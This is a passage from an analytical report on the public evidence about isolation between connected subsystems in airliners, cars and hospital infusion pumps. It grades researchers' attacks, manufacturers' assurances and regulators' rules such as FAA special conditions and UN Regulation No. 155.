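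FBI agents traced the aircraft that Roberts had taken to Chicago and found signs of tampering on the entertainment boxes under his seat and the one next to it. One cover was about half an inch open. This suggests that somebody had interfered with the entertainment equipment, but it is not evidence of whether anyone could reach the engines from there. Agents also wrote that they believed Roberts could reach flight controls, but they were asking a judge for a warrant, which gave them good reason to accept his claims. They had not charged him when Barrera reported the story.

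A United spokesman told the Associated Press that the airline was confident nobody could reach its flight controls "through techniques he described", which is a narrower assurance than saying nobody could reach them at all. Boeing's statement, which Science Times quoted, conceded that entertainment systems receive position data and "have communication links", but maintained that the design isolates them from critical systems. Boeing was therefore claiming that a barrier protects connected systems. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, asked what form the isolation took. He told the Associated Press that some kind of link existed, that engineers can build one very securely or not very securely, and that he had no way of knowing which they had done.

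By the grades of evidence in the first section, the sideways flight is an allegation. The doubts about it are substantial, and it should not count as a failure of isolation. Boeing's assurance also had no published support, so outsiders learned nothing about the barrier from the episode.

### The parked 757

In November 2017 Robert Hickey, who managed aviation research at DHS, told a conference that his team had broken into a Boeing 757 by radio in 2016. The aircraft was parked at an airport in New Jersey, and Hickey said his team had no help from insiders and did not touch it. He gave few other details because the work was classified.

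Boeing replied that it had watched the test and received a briefing on the results, and that it firmly believed the test had revealed no vulnerability in the 757 or any other Boeing aircraft.

Hickey's account is better evidence than Roberts's, because a named official described a test on a real aircraft and Boeing agreed that the test took place. But the two sides disagreed about the result, and neither published anything that would let others judge who was right. It isn't clear which system the team got into. Breaking into a communications unit is in some sense breaking into an aircraft, but an intruder can do it without getting near the flight controls. The team also got in by radio from outside the aircraft, so the test isn't direct evidence about passenger networks.

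GAO wrote in October 2020, almost three years after Hickey's talk, that there had been no reports of successful cyberattacks on avionics. Either GAO did not think the team had reached the avionics, or it did not count a government test as an attack. Until DHS releases the results of the 757 test, outsiders cannot tell which barrier failed, so the test does not refute any specific claim of isolation.

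### The flaws in the 787's software

In August 2019 Ruben Santamarta, a researcher at the security firm IOActive, presented flaws he had found in 787 software leaked from Boeing. The flaws were in a component that serves the crew and mechanics and sits between the passenger systems and the flight controls. He suggested that exploiting them could be one step in moving from the entertainment system to the flight controls and sensors, according to Greenberg's *A Boeing Code Leak Exposes Security Flaws Deep in a 787's Guts*. Airbus had hinted at this two-step route in its 2007 comment.

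Santamarta acknowledged that he did not have a full picture of the aircraft and could not confirm the route without a 787, which costs about $250 million. His work is therefore graded as analysis of software, the fourth of the report's five grades.

Boeing denied that the attack was possible. It argued that Santamarta had examined one part of the network, and that other protections in the aircraft would stop anyone from exploiting the flaws or going further. Boeing also told reporters that its engineers had tried to exploit the flaws on a real 787 and failed. If so, Boeing had better evidence than Santamarta did, since it tested the whole aircraft and he read part of the code. But the engineers were testing their employer's product, and Boeing did not publish what they tried.

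Bruce Schneier (2019) relayed the story in *Software Vulnerabilities in the Boeing 787*, and one of his readers wished that Boeing would let the researchers test on a real 787 instead of dismissing them. But GAO reported that after a researcher, presumably Santamarta, made claims in 2019, Boeing set up a formal process for outsiders to report vulnerabilities.

Before Santamarta's talk, outsiders could suppose that the intermediate component was sound, but after Boeing's reply they had to trust other layers of defence that they had not seen. Boeing may well have been right, because a layered defence can survive a flaw in one layer, though the flaws do count against any claim that every layer was strong.

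### Who tests the barrier?

Few researchers can buy an airliner, so some at the University of California San Diego bought secondhand Boeing 737 computers and wired them together as they would be on the aircraft. Hackaday described how they changed what the pilots' display showed by attaching a small device to the wiring. This laboratory result concerns a different boundary and does not show a way in from a passenger's seat. Somebody would need physical access to the aircraft to fit the device, a requirement that Kaspersky's *How to hack a Boeing 737 in 60 seconds for just $100* mentions less prominently than the price.

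Aircraft manufacturers do most of the security testing. GAO found in 2020 that a manufacturer proposes the security tests for a new aircraft and negotiates them with the FAA, whose engineers watch the tests and review the results. FAA inspectors relied on the manufacturer to explain its systems and point out any problems, and did not study the system diagrams for weaknesses themselves. The FAA returned the written risk assessments to the manufacturer because they were proprietary, and kept no copies.

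Most manufacturers told GAO that they did not normally hire independent testers. However, Airbus had invited security agencies from France, Germany and the United Kingdom to try to break into its systems, and Boeing had recently let outside experts test one aircraft at the FAA's request. The FAA did not require manufacturers to tell airlines what testing they had done or whether anyone independent had been involved, so an airline that flies 787s might know little about the barrier between the passenger network and the flight systems.

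The FAA had limited capacity to oversee aviation cybersecurity. Officials estimated that 101 people in its certification office together spent about 24,000 hours a year on it, or about six working weeks each. Industry representatives said it was not always clear that FAA engineers understood the test results they reviewed. A laboratory that Congress had funded partly to examine avionics risks was not testing avionics.

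GAO also wanted the FAA to consider regular independent tests on aircraft already in service. All the airlines GAO spoke to supported such testing but were nervous about doing it alone, because a test that altered an aircraft's software could invalidate its certificate of airworthiness. The FAA rejected the idea, arguing that the tests might corrupt aircraft systems and endanger flights. This is a serious objection to careless testing, but it is less convincing if the airline withdraws the aircraft from service and restores it to a known state before it flies again.

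GAO's website now lists all six recommendations in *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2020) as implemented. For some, the FAA made changes, such as new training for its engineers. The recommendation on aircraft in service asked the FAA only to "review and consider" its procedures. GAO closed it after the FAA decided that they were sufficient, so its "implemented" status does not mean that anyone has begun independent tests on the fleet.

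### What the public evidence shows

No public evidence shows that a passenger network has affected the flight controls of an aircraft in service. The connection between passenger and flight systems is documented, as are flaws in a system between them. But nobody has publicly demonstrated a complete attack from the cabin to the controls, even on a parked aircraft.

GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (July 2026) repeated that there had been no reports of successful cyberattacks on avionics. The FAA handles more than 44,000 flights a day, and investigators examine serious accidents far more thoroughly than car crashes, so somebody would probably have noticed if passengers had been interfering with engines. The record is therefore good evidence that such attacks have been rare or absent, which is what matters most to passengers.

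It is much weaker evidence that an attack is impossible, because so few independent people have been able to try. GAO's latest report is also less clear-cut than its headline finding. It mentions reports that attackers had exploited vulnerabilities "in avionics and ground systems", without distinguishing between the two, and lists poor separation between networks among those vulnerabilities. The incidents may all have involved ground equipment, but GAO did not say.

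Regulators have sometimes acted on access to an aircraft's network without waiting for an attack. In January 2025 Transport Canada ordered the correction of an unsafe condition on certain Bombardier aircraft. The FAA adopted its own directive in February 2026, requiring locking features on network interfaces to keep unauthorised people out, according to National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026). The directives show that the authorities considered the existing access unsafe, but not that a passenger had used it or could have reached the flight controls that way.

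### From one aircraft at a time to a general rule

The FAA expected to need the 787's special conditions only until the industry agreed on general guidance, but it was still writing special conditions 18 years later. In June 2026 it issued a set for Honeywell's upgrade of the Boeing 757-200, which connects the aircraft to outside networks in ways its designers never planned (PolicyRisk's *FAA Issues Cyber-Security Rules for Vintage Boeing 757s* (2026)). Another set, for Honeywell's modification of the Dassault Falcon 900EX business jet, covers access from inside the cabin and, like the 787's, requires a design that prevents inadvertent or malicious changes (PolicyRisk's *FAA Adds Cyber Rules for Luxury Jet Networks* (2026)).

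Upgrades like these can remove an older aircraft's isolation, because nobody designed that isolation as a feature. GAO warned in 2020 that old avionics generally lack security controls because their makers built them before anybody thought of connecting them. The upgrades therefore weaken the common argument that older aircraft are safe because they predate such connections.

Writing rules one aircraft at a time also subjects manufacturers to different rules. Industry representatives told GAO that a standard regulation would be clearer, and FAA officials agreed. The FAA began work on one in 2013 but stopped because it wanted more research. In late 2014 it asked an advisory committee for recommendations. In 2018 Congress directed the FAA to consider requiring protection for flight systems, particularly against access through passenger entertainment systems. FAA officials told GAO in 2020 that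 they were preparing for a rulemaking in June 2021. The FAA published its proposal in August 2024.

The proposed rule would apply to engines, propellers and large aircraft, meaning those with more than 19 passenger seats or a takeoff weight above 19,000 pounds, according to Flying's *FAA Proposes New Cybersecurity Standards for Aircraft*. Manufacturers would have to assess the security risks and deal with the vulnerabilities they find. This is close to what Airbus asked for in 2007, and it is a better requirement than preventing "all" adverse impacts because a manufacturer can show that it has met it. But the new rule is narrower than the 787's condition, which covered accidental changes as well as malicious ones, because it addresses only "intentional unauthorized electronic interactions". Accidents would presumably fall under the ordinary rules on equipment failure, but those might miss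 a case like Hatch, where the equipment worked as its designers intended and still shut down a reactor.

Chemical Facility Security News (2026) reported that, as of 1 June 2026, the FAA had not sent a final rule to the White House budget office, which reviews major regulations before agencies publish them. In July, GAO still described the rule as a proposal. It judged that the proposal and the special conditions together matched good practice for reducing cybersecurity risk, provided that the FAA adopted the proposed text unchanged.

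## Cars: separate buses and the gateways between them, 2010 to 2026

The public evidence about cars is much better than the evidence about aircraft, because many researchers can afford to buy a car. Several teams have published how a car's components were connected and what they managed to do through those connections.

The car in the earliest of these studies had just under 30 small computers, and a luxury car of the time might have had 70. A message on a CAN bus reaches every computer on it and carries no proof of who sent it, so a compromised computer can imitate any other on the same bus. Makers usually divided the computers among two or more buses. Typically, a fast bus served the engine and brakes, and a slower, cheaper one served the radio, door locks and heating.

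In *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010), Karl Koscher and colleagues examined this arrangement and noted that the relevant standard implicitly treated the fast bus as the trusted one. A gateway between the two buses was supposed to accept new software only from the fast bus, so that a compromised radio could not rewrite it.

*Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues, 2011) reported that, according to industry experts, carmakers had often separated the two buses for bandwidth and ease of integration, "not necessarily security". This corrected the same researchers' view from a year earlier, when Koscher's team had seen the separation as a security barrier. Anyone who concluded from a diagram of two buses that the radio could not reach the brakes may have been relying on an isolation claim that no maker had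 made.

### Two components on both buses

Koscher and colleagues bought two 2009 cars of the same model. They tested parts on a bench, then a whole car on jack stands, and finally a moving car on a closed runway. They sent messages from a laptop plugged into the port under the dashboard that mechanics use. The team could stop the engine, falsify the speedometer, apply the brakes on individual wheels and prevent the driver from braking. Many of the attacks also worked on the runway, at speeds up to 40 mph.

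Two components, the body controller and the telematics unit, were attached to both buses. The body controller regulated what passed between them. The telematics unit had its own mobile connection and could call for help after a crash. It was not designed as a gateway, but it accepted new software from the slow bus, which went against the spirit of the standard. The team used the slow bus to load its own code onto the unit, which then sent messages on the fast bus.

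Even perfect filtering by the body controller would have made no difference. This was an alterable gateway, and an awkward one because a designer listing the car's gateways might have left it out.

Checkoway and colleagues concluded that compromising any component on any of this car's buses, even the CD player, was enough to compromise the whole vehicle. Some components have to be on several buses so that, for example, seat belts can tighten when the car predicts a crash. An intruder who changes the software in one of those components can cross from bus to bus.

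### The objection about physical access

Critics of the 2010 study replied that somebody who can plug a laptop into a car can also cut its brake lines. Checkoway and colleagues called this criticism "justifiable" and set out to discover whether an intruder needed to touch the car at all. They studied three kinds of access:

- Indirect physical access, in which somebody else unknowingly brings the harmful data to the car. A driver might insert a music disc, or a mechanic might connect an infected diagnostic tool.
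- Short-range wireless, such as the Bluetooth link that connects a driver's phone.
- Long-range wireless, such as the mobile connection in the telematics unit.

The team found at least one working route of each kind. Every vulnerability it demonstrated gave complete control of the car's computer systems, because nothing on the buses stopped an intruder who had reached them. The researchers tested two equivalent cars to make sure the results were not peculiar to one. The maker had produced between 100,000 and 200,000 cars of that model that year.

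The objection persisted despite this, partly because the researchers named neither the car nor its maker and kept the details of their methods private. WIRED later identified the car as a Chevrolet Impala, made by General Motors, although other researchers had believed it was a Malibu. The team had told General Motors and NHTSA in the spring of 2010, and the company took nearly five years to fully protect its vehicles. The researchers' discretion kept a dangerous technique from spreading, but it also left customers without the information they needed to complain.

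By contrast, two other researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, published the messages they had used to control a Ford Escape and a Toyota Prius, again with a laptop plugged into the car. Toyota responded that it and the industry concentrated on preventing remote wireless attacks, and that it believed its systems were "robust and secure". Miller told Scientific American, in *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*, that manufacturers "blew us off because they said we required physical access", so the two decided to attack a car remotely.

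### The Jeep Cherokee and its two chips

Miller and Valasek compared the architecture of many car models in 2014 and chose the Jeep Cherokee because it was one of three that combined many entry points for attackers, a simple internal network and many computer-controlled features. Their success is excellent evidence about the Jeep, but this selection makes it poor evidence about the average car of 2014.

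The Jeep's radio, the touchscreen unit in the dashboard, was attached to both of the car's CAN buses. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) explains that the steering was not on a separate bus that the radio could not reach. The paper's component list nevertheless marks the radio "Not a Bridge".

There was some truth in that label because of how the radio worked inside. It contained two chips. The main processor ran the screen, the apps and the mobile connection, so it was the part exposed to outsiders, but it could not send messages on the buses itself. A second chip handled the buses. When the researchers took over the main processor from a distance, they could change the radio station or the air conditioning but still could not touch the brakes. (Some infusion pumps have a similar division between two circuit boards.)

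The barrier failed because the main processor could replace the second chip's software, and nothing checked where the new software came from. The researchers loaded a modified version that would send any messages they chose. The label "Not a Bridge" may have been accurate when the radio left the factory, but it was no longer accurate after the software changed.

On 21 July 2015 *Wired* published an account of a reporter driving the Jeep while Miller and Valasek controlled parts of it remotely. They disabled the transmission, and the reporter had to stop and restart the car to restore it. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015), which relied on the *Wired* article, they could also stop the engine and apply or disable the brakes at lower speeds. At the time they could turn the steering wheel only when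 the Jeep was in reverse.

These limits came from the components that received the messages. The Prius's brake controller had obeyed whichever message arrived more often, real or false. When the Jeep's brake controller received contradictory messages, it switched off collision prevention and did not brake. To control the steering completely, Valasek and Miller first had to silence the component that normally sent the steering messages, which they could do only at low speed. A receiver that checked whether its messages made sense had therefore provided some protection after the gateway had failed.

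Miller later wrote that "further research" allowed the pair to control steering and braking at speed. Their 2016 demonstration of this used a laptop plugged into the car, so it does not show what an attacker could have done to the Jeep over a mobile network in 2015.

### What Fiat Chrysler said

FCA US, Fiat Chrysler's American arm, first replied publicly in *Unhacking the hacked Jeep® SUV* (2015), which said that the company knew of no real-world unauthorised remote hack of any of its vehicles. The company had known of a problem for some time. In a chronology for the regulator, FCA US (2015) disclosed that an outside firm had tested the radios in January 2014 and found that they accepted commands from unauthenticated sources through a communications port left open by mistake. FCA US put improvements into new 2015 models from July 2014, but owners of 2013 and 2014 models had to wait until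 July 2015.

Within days of the *Wired* article, the mobile carrier, Sprint, blocked access to the open port across its network, and NHTSA asked for a formal safety recall. Fiat Chrysler dated the block to 23 July, while the researchers dated it to 24 July. On 24 July, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States and offered owners new software on a USB drive.

The block was quick and required nothing from owners. FCA US said the block removed "the known risk of long-range, remote hacking", which agrees with the researchers' account. The researchers added that an intruder close to an unpatched car could still get in over Wi-Fi or with a small mobile base station. The block and the new radio software, as the company described it, both stopped outsiders from reaching the radio, but neither put a stronger barrier between the radio's two chips.

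Two of the company's other statements deserve more scepticism. FCA US's *Statement* (2015), which announced the recall, said "No defect has been found" and that the manipulation had required "prolonged physical access to a subject vehicle". Miller had worked for months on a Jeep he owned, so the second statement was true of the research. But once he had developed the method, he could use it on other people's cars without touching them. A customer who read the statement quickly would have misunderstood the risk.

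An internal committee had decided that the vulnerability did not meet the legal definition of a defect. The company emphasised that it had received no complaints, warranty claims or reports of injury, but the car was not equipped to report attacks. In *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car*, Miller (2019) recalls that he and Valasek attacked the Jeep hundreds of times and reprogrammed its components tens of times, and it never alerted Chrysler. He adds that the attack left almost no forensic evidence. There were probably no criminal attacks, since the method took experts so long to develop, but the lack of complaints is weak evidence for that.

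The number of cars at risk is less certain than the number recalled. In their 2015 paper, Valasek and Miller estimated that hundreds of thousands of vehicles were vulnerable. By 2019, Miller wrote that they could have compromised any of 1.4 million, which is the recall figure. That figure counts vehicles with certain radios, and the regulator and the manufacturer both had reason to include too many.

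Miller's main regret was that the second chip did not check its new software before accepting it. If it had, he writes, he doubts that he and Valasek would have continued, and they would have shown only that they could take over the radio. He also complains that outsiders cannot find out which carmakers have a gateway between the radio and the steering, or which gateways check their software. He wrote this while working on security at Cruise, a driverless car company.

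### Tesla's gateway, 2016 and 2017

The industry's main answer was a central gateway, a separate component that all traffic between the entertainment unit and the driving systems has to pass through. Tesla's Model S already had one, which was meant to pass only certain commands from the touchscreen computer to the components that drive the car.

In 2016, researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab took over a Tesla's touchscreen computer through its web browser. The gateway still stopped them from commanding the brakes. They then replaced the gateway's software with their own (Help Net Security, *Tesla introduces code signing to harden their cars' security*). CISA's advisory, *Tesla Gateway ECU Vulnerability*, attributes the access to a flaw in how the gateway validated software. Fortune (2016) reported that the researchers applied the brakes of a moving car, turned on its wipers and opened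 its trunk.

According to the advisory, an attack would be difficult because it required a chain of several flaws, and the browser had to be running. Tesla said that a driver would have to join a malicious Wi-Fi network manually and then visit an infected page, but the researchers said that the car could connect by itself. An attack would have been more likely if the researchers were right, but both sides accepted that the gateway had failed.

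Tesla sent out a repair within ten days of the report, according to *Free-Fall* (Nie, Liu and Du, 2017). The repair fixed the browser and the operating system and introduced code signing for the components on the CAN bus. With code signing, the maker signs each new version of the software with a secret key. The component checks the signature before installing anything and refuses software that someone else has written or altered. In an article carried by Zeus News, JB Straubel, then Tesla's chief technical officer, said that "the browser vulnerability is not the real issue". He was right to worry more about the gateway, because Tesla could not hope to find every flaw in the browser.

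Straubel said Tesla had been working on code signing for months before the report. Most large carmakers had resisted it. Josh Corman, a founder of the security group I Am the Cavalry, explained in the same article that the carmakers' suppliers, dealers and independent mechanics all have reasons to change a car's software, and that Tesla had more control over these groups.

In July 2017, Keen Security Lab's *New Car Hacking Research* announced that the team had bypassed Tesla's code signing and again sent messages of its choice on the CAN bus, this time on cars with the latest software. To demonstrate control of many components at once, the team made a Model X flash its lights in a choreographed show. Tesla confirmed the flaws and sent out fixes over the air that month. Most active cars had the fixes by the time of the announcement, which does not give the date the lab first told Tesla. The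 full technical account, *Over-the-Air* by Nie, Liu and colleagues, lists the gateway among the components they compromised.

Code signing was useful. Miller reasonably thought it would have stopped him, and Keen Security Lab, a professional team with experience of this particular car, needed further undiscovered flaws to succeed. But a claim that nobody can change the gateway's software was false in 2016 and remained false in 2017, after Tesla had installed code signing, the standard remedy.

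Zero Day Initiative (2023), a programme that buys and reports vulnerabilities, later described a similar flaw in how the Tesla Model 3 handled software updates. An intruder who already controlled the entertainment system could use the flaw to run code on the gateway. Researchers reported it to Tesla on 30 March 2023, and Tesla fixed it in software release 2023.12. The advisory does not mention any effect on the brakes or steering, so it is evidence that the gateway could be compromised, but not that an intruder could control the car.

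### BMW's gateway, 2018 and 2019

The BMW studies are more instructive about filters, because the researchers got messages past the gateway without replacing its software.

BMW's central gateway connected separate buses for the engine, chassis, body and entertainment system. The entertainment system also had an Ethernet connection, but a switch blocked it from reaching the gateway "for secure isolation", so the CAN bus was the remaining route. The entertainment system and the telematics unit legitimately needed to send certain diagnostic messages through the gateway, for example to collect information about the car's condition and send it to BMW. A whitelist of permitted commands was supposed to block everything else.

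Keen Security Lab found logic errors in BMW's gateway. *0-days & Mitigations* (Cai, Wang and Zhang, 2019) reports that the team could use functions intended for standard diagnosis and data collection to pass on messages that BMW had never meant to allow. This is a misused permitted channel, in this report's terms. Confirming that the gateway's software was BMW's own, unmodified and correctly signed would not have revealed the problem.

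The effects were less dramatic than in the Jeep. The researchers could reset individual components, which made some functions temporarily unavailable, or reset the whole vehicle. They could move the driver's seat, but only below 6 km/h. Most components still answered diagnostic messages at normal driving speed, which was more worrying because no mechanic could be working on the car then. Resetting the wrong component on a motorway could be dangerous, but the researchers reported no loss of steering or brakes.

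Keen Security Lab's *New Vehicle Security Research by KeenLab* (2018) reported 14 vulnerabilities in BMW cars, confirmed in "an experimental environment". BMW stressed that they were hard to exploit. It told iTnews (*BMW's in-car systems found to contain 14 flaws*) that nine of the attack scenarios required a physical connection or a position very near the car, and five used the mobile network. Those five required the attacker to imitate a mobile base station. The researchers estimated that with amplifiers this could work from hundreds of metres away, even on a moving car. The attacker had to be much closer than in the Jeep attack, but still did not need to touch the car.

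The lab reported its findings on 25 February 2018, and BMW confirmed them all by 9 March. BMW began reconfiguring affected cars remotely in mid-April and completed the worldwide rollout that summer. The countermeasure that BMW's engineers describe in most detail made the telematics unit ignore forged remote commands, such as one to unlock the doors. Like Sprint's block, it made the car harder to break into remotely. Owners had to install an optional update to get other improvements, and some presumably never did.

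BMW gave the researchers an award, and two of its engineers contributed to the 2019 paper, so the company and its critics signed the same description of the flaws. The paper's criticism of BMW is not especially mild, even though accepting a manufacturer's prize could make researchers lenient. Outsiders learned far more from the paper than from Boeing's unpublished tests of the 787.

### Why the gateway has to be alterable

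Carmakers have good reasons to keep a gateway's software changeable, even though the gateway is a safety barrier. Gateways contain mistakes, as BMW's did, and a carmaker that cannot change the software can correct them only by replacing the part. New features may also need new messages, which have to be added to the list of permitted ones.

Delivering the new software over the air creates a problem, because the component with the internet connection is usually the entertainment or telematics unit, which outsiders can reach. That unit or something near it has to download the update and pass it to the gateway, so the untrusted system delivers the software that is supposed to restrain it.

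Signatures let an uncompromised gateway detect software that was altered by a compromised system delivering it. This protection depends on the code that checks the signature, on every other route by which software can enter the gateway, and on the maker keeping its key secret. The Model 3 had a signature system by 2023, but the flaw of that year was an error in handling updates.

A physical barrier to updates would be stronger, such as the aircraft switch that prevents software loading unless the wheels bear weight. A carmaker could require a mechanic to press a button. Closing the remote route to the gateway would make an attack harder, but it would also slow every future repair. Fiat Chrysler had to post USB drives to owners in 2015, whereas Tesla repaired its cars in ten days without asking owners to do anything. For a car that will be on the road for 15 years, remote updates with carefully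 checked signatures are probably the better choice, but the maker can then no longer claim that the entertainment unit has no way of affecting the gateway.

### What UN Regulation No. 155 asks makers to show

UN Regulation No. 155, which came into force in January 2021, made car cybersecurity a condition of sale in the countries that apply it. The European Union has required it for new vehicle types since July 2022 and for all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States does not apply it. American makers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance is voluntary.

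The regulation requires a maker first to show an approval authority that it has a working system for managing cybersecurity across the company, from design until the cars are no longer in use. The certificate for this system lasts at most three years. For each type of vehicle, the maker must then identify the critical elements, assess the risks to them and to their connections, add proportionate protections, and test whether these work before the vehicle goes on sale. The maker must also be able to detect attacks on cars in use, and must report to the authority at least once a year.

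An annex lists threats that every maker has to consider, including two weaknesses found in the Jeep: unnecessary open ports, and unprotected gateways that let an intruder bypass network separation and send messages on a CAN bus.

Like the standard Airbus wanted for the 787, the regulation requires an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It does not require makers to separate their buses, fit a gateway or prove that the entertainment unit *cannot* affect the brakes. Requiring such an argument is more honest than requiring proof. Makers must also monitor cars in use, which addresses Miller's complaint that the Jeep never reported anything. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the European Union in 2024 because redesigning its older electronics to comply with the rules was not worthwhile.

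The rules help the public less than they could, because the risk assessments and test results go to the authority and its appointed inspectors, not to buyers. A driver can learn from a certificate that someone competent has examined the maker's argument, but not whether the gateway checks signatures, what it lets through, or whether anyone independent has tried to get past it. The rules also don't cover millions of older cars.

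### Cases from 2025 and 2026

*Remote Exploitation of Nissan Leaf* (Evdokimov, 2025) studies an electric car built in 2020, before the regulation applied. The Leaf had a more cautious design than the Jeep, with a separate gateway that filtered CAN messages. The researchers, from the security firm PCAutomotive, built a test bench from units bought online and parts from a junkyard in Budapest. They reported that an intruder could enter through the entertainment unit and eventually turn the steering wheel, even while the car was moving. The flaws they listed included inadequate filtering of traffic between the buses, so the gateway, like BMW's, let through messages it should have blocked.

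A few months later the same firm published a set of Bluetooth flaws, called PerfektBlue, in software used by Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and Skoda. The firm took over entertainment units but did not demonstrate control of anything beyond them. Volkswagen replied that nobody could use the flaws to interfere with steering, brakes or driver assistance, because those functions are on a different control unit with its own protection. The research does not contradict this claim of isolation, but the researchers had not tested it, and Volkswagen published no test. At the Pwn2Own Automotive contest in January 2026, a team from the security company Synacktiv took over a Tesla's entertainment system through its USB port. The organisers rewarded that result by itself, so it is not evidence about the security of the gateway.

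These cases would show that the gateway held only if somebody had taken over the entertainment unit, made a serious attempt on the gateway and reported that the attempt failed. Researchers rarely publish such failures, because they win prizes and conference slots for getting in. Miller admitted that with a better gateway he and Valasek would have stopped at the radio and written about that. When a gateway works, the only published result may therefore be a paper about the entertainment unit in front of it.

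This bias makes cars look less secure in the published record than they probably are. Keen Security Lab and the Jeep researchers chose their targets and reported their successes, so nobody can use their results to estimate what fraction of gateways would fail. The results do show that having a gateway does not guarantee that a car is safe from its entertainment unit. A buyer assessing a particular model would need to know who attacked its gateway, for how long and with what result, and in most cases the maker or the approval authority has that information on file.

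## Infusion pumps: the communications module and the pump, 2014 to 2026

An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. A modern hospital pump usually contains at least two computers. One is the communications module, which connects to the hospital network by cable or Wi-Fi. Another drives the motor that delivers the drug. A cable or bus joins them, much as a link joined the two chips in the Jeep's radio.

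The network connection is there partly for safety. Hospitals use it to send every pump a drug library, which lists drugs with their usual concentrations and dose limits. If a nurse enters ten times the normal dose, the pump can flag the error. Hospitals that disconnect their pumps have to load the library into each one by hand, which is slow and leads to mistakes, so isolating a pump completely can also put patients at risk.

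Pump makers have claimed that the communications module and the pump's own computer are connected but separate, and that an intruder who takes over the module still cannot change the dose.

### Hospira's "separation"

In May 2014 the US government began working with the manufacturer Hospira on flaws that Billy Rios, an independent researcher, had found in its LifeCare PCA pain-relief pump. Rios recommended that Hospira check its other models too. Five months later he heard that the company was "not interested in verifying that ...", according to Naked Security's *Flaw in Hospira hospital drug pumps could let through fatal doses*.

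Rios had also told Hospira that hackers could replace the software on its pumps. According to Rios, whose account Boing Boing quoted from *Wired*, the company "didn't believe it could be done" because there was "separation" between the communications module and the pump's circuit board. Campus Safety Magazine's *Researcher Finds Hacking Vulnerabilities in Hospital's Drug Pumps* (2015) gives a stronger version, in which Hospira said the two parts weren't connected at all. Both versions seem to come from Rios, and Hospira did not answer *Wired*'s request for comment, so its exact claim is uncertain.

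The first official warning came on 5 May 2015 from ICS-CERT, a unit of the US Department of Homeland Security that dealt with industrial and medical equipment. In *Hospira LifeCare PCA Infusion System Vulnerabilities* (2015), ICS-CERT wrote that an intruder could alter the pump's drug library, settings and software updates. In the same paragraph, it relayed Hospira's assurance that nobody could operate the pump remotely, because a clinician had to stand at it and enter the dose. ICS-CERT repeated the assurance in an update on 13 May.

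The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, took a different view that month. It warned that an intruder could "access the pump remotely and modify the dosage it delivers" (Crotti, 2015). Hospira replied that its pumps were "designed to ensure only a clinician can start, stop or change an infusion". That reply described how the pump's software is meant to behave, which gives little assurance if an intruder can replace the software.

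### What the cable carried

Rios bought other Hospira pumps and examined them. On 8 June 2015 he announced that the Plum A+ and the Symbiq had the same problems, although the FDA had reportedly asked him to hold the information back (Gaffney (2015), in *Security Researcher Says Additional Hospira Infusion Pumps Vulnerable to Hacking*). He told *Wired* that the two modules looked separate in the design, but anyone who opened the case could see a serial cable between them. Hospira used that cable to send software updates to the pump, which did not check where an update had come from.

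If Hospira said that the communications module and the pump were not connected, the claim was false and the cable was an undeclared connection. If it said only that they were separate, the failure was misuse of a permitted channel, since the cable was there for updates and would carry an update from anyone. Hospira as a company must have known about the cable, but the people who answered Rios may not have.

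ICS-CERT published a further advisory, *Hospira Plum A+ and Symbiq Infusion Systems Vulnerabilities* (2015), that month. It also revised its LifeCare advisory a second time. ICS-CERT dropped Hospira's assurance about remote operation and warned that in the worst case an attacker might affect the pump's "core functions". By the end of July the position was as follows:

| Pump | Versions | Official warning | Hospira's position |
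|---|---|---|---|
| LifeCare PCA | 5.0 and earlier | Attacker might affect core functions | Accepted some flaws, had not validated others |
| Plum A+ and Plum A+3 | 13.4 and 13.6, and earlier | Attacker might affect core functions | Had not validated that unauthorised devices could send new software or commands |
| Symbiq | 3.13 and earlier | Attacker could control the pump and change the dose | Confirmed |

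The evidence is best for the Symbiq. Rios and Kyle Kamke, of the firm Ramparts, developed a working demonstration of the flaw, and Hospira verified the flaw but said no other model had it (ICS-CERT's *Hospira Symbiq Infusion System Vulnerability* (2015)). On 31 July, the FDA "strongly" encouraged hospitals to stop using the pump (*Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Hospira Symbiq Infusion System* (2015)). This had little effect on Hospira, which had announced in 2013 that it would retire the Symbiq for unrelated reasons.

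The Plum A+ mattered more because hospitals had at least 325,000 of them, by Boing Boing's figure, but the evidence about it is weaker. Rios had found the cable and the missing check, but in June he was still planning the demonstration to prove Hospira wrong. The evidence for the Plum A+ therefore belongs in the fourth grade, analysis. It disproves the "not connected" claim but does not establish that somebody could change a dose.

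Hospira said that its next model, the Plum 360, had a different architecture and none of the reported flaws. Chemical Facility Security News saw no sign that Rios had been able to check this. By then Hospira was relying mainly on firewalls that hospitals had to build and maintain. It told Naked Security that an attacker would first have to get through these firewalls, which it called "the first and strongest defense against tampering".

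### The Medfusion 4000

Smiths Medical's Medfusion 4000 gives small doses from a syringe, often to patients in acute care. In September 2017 ICS-CERT published eight flaws that another independent researcher, Scott Gayou, had found in versions 1.1, 1.5 and 1.6. The advisory, *Smiths Medical Medfusion 4000 Wireless Syringe Infusion Pump Vulnerabilities* (2017), warned that, "despite the segmented design", an attacker might be able to compromise both the communications module and the module that delivers the drug.

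Smiths Medical replied that an attack in a clinical setting was "highly unlikely", as Mezher (2017) reported in *DHS Warns of 8 Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in Smiths Medical Wireless Infusion Pumps*. This is compatible with ICS-CERT's statement, which was about whether an attack was possible rather than how likely it was. ICS-CERT agreed that an attack would take high skill and that the pump rarely received the input needed for the most direct attack.

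Smiths Medical did make narrower isolation claims about two of the flaws. It judged that one could crash the communications module without disturbing drug delivery, and that the effects of the other would stay inside that module. ICS-CERT attributed both judgments to the company and did not contradict them. Nobody published a demonstration of an attack crossing from one module to the other, so the Medfusion case also counts as analysis. Smiths Medical released a repaired version, 1.6.1.

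### B. Braun: a doubled dose on the bench

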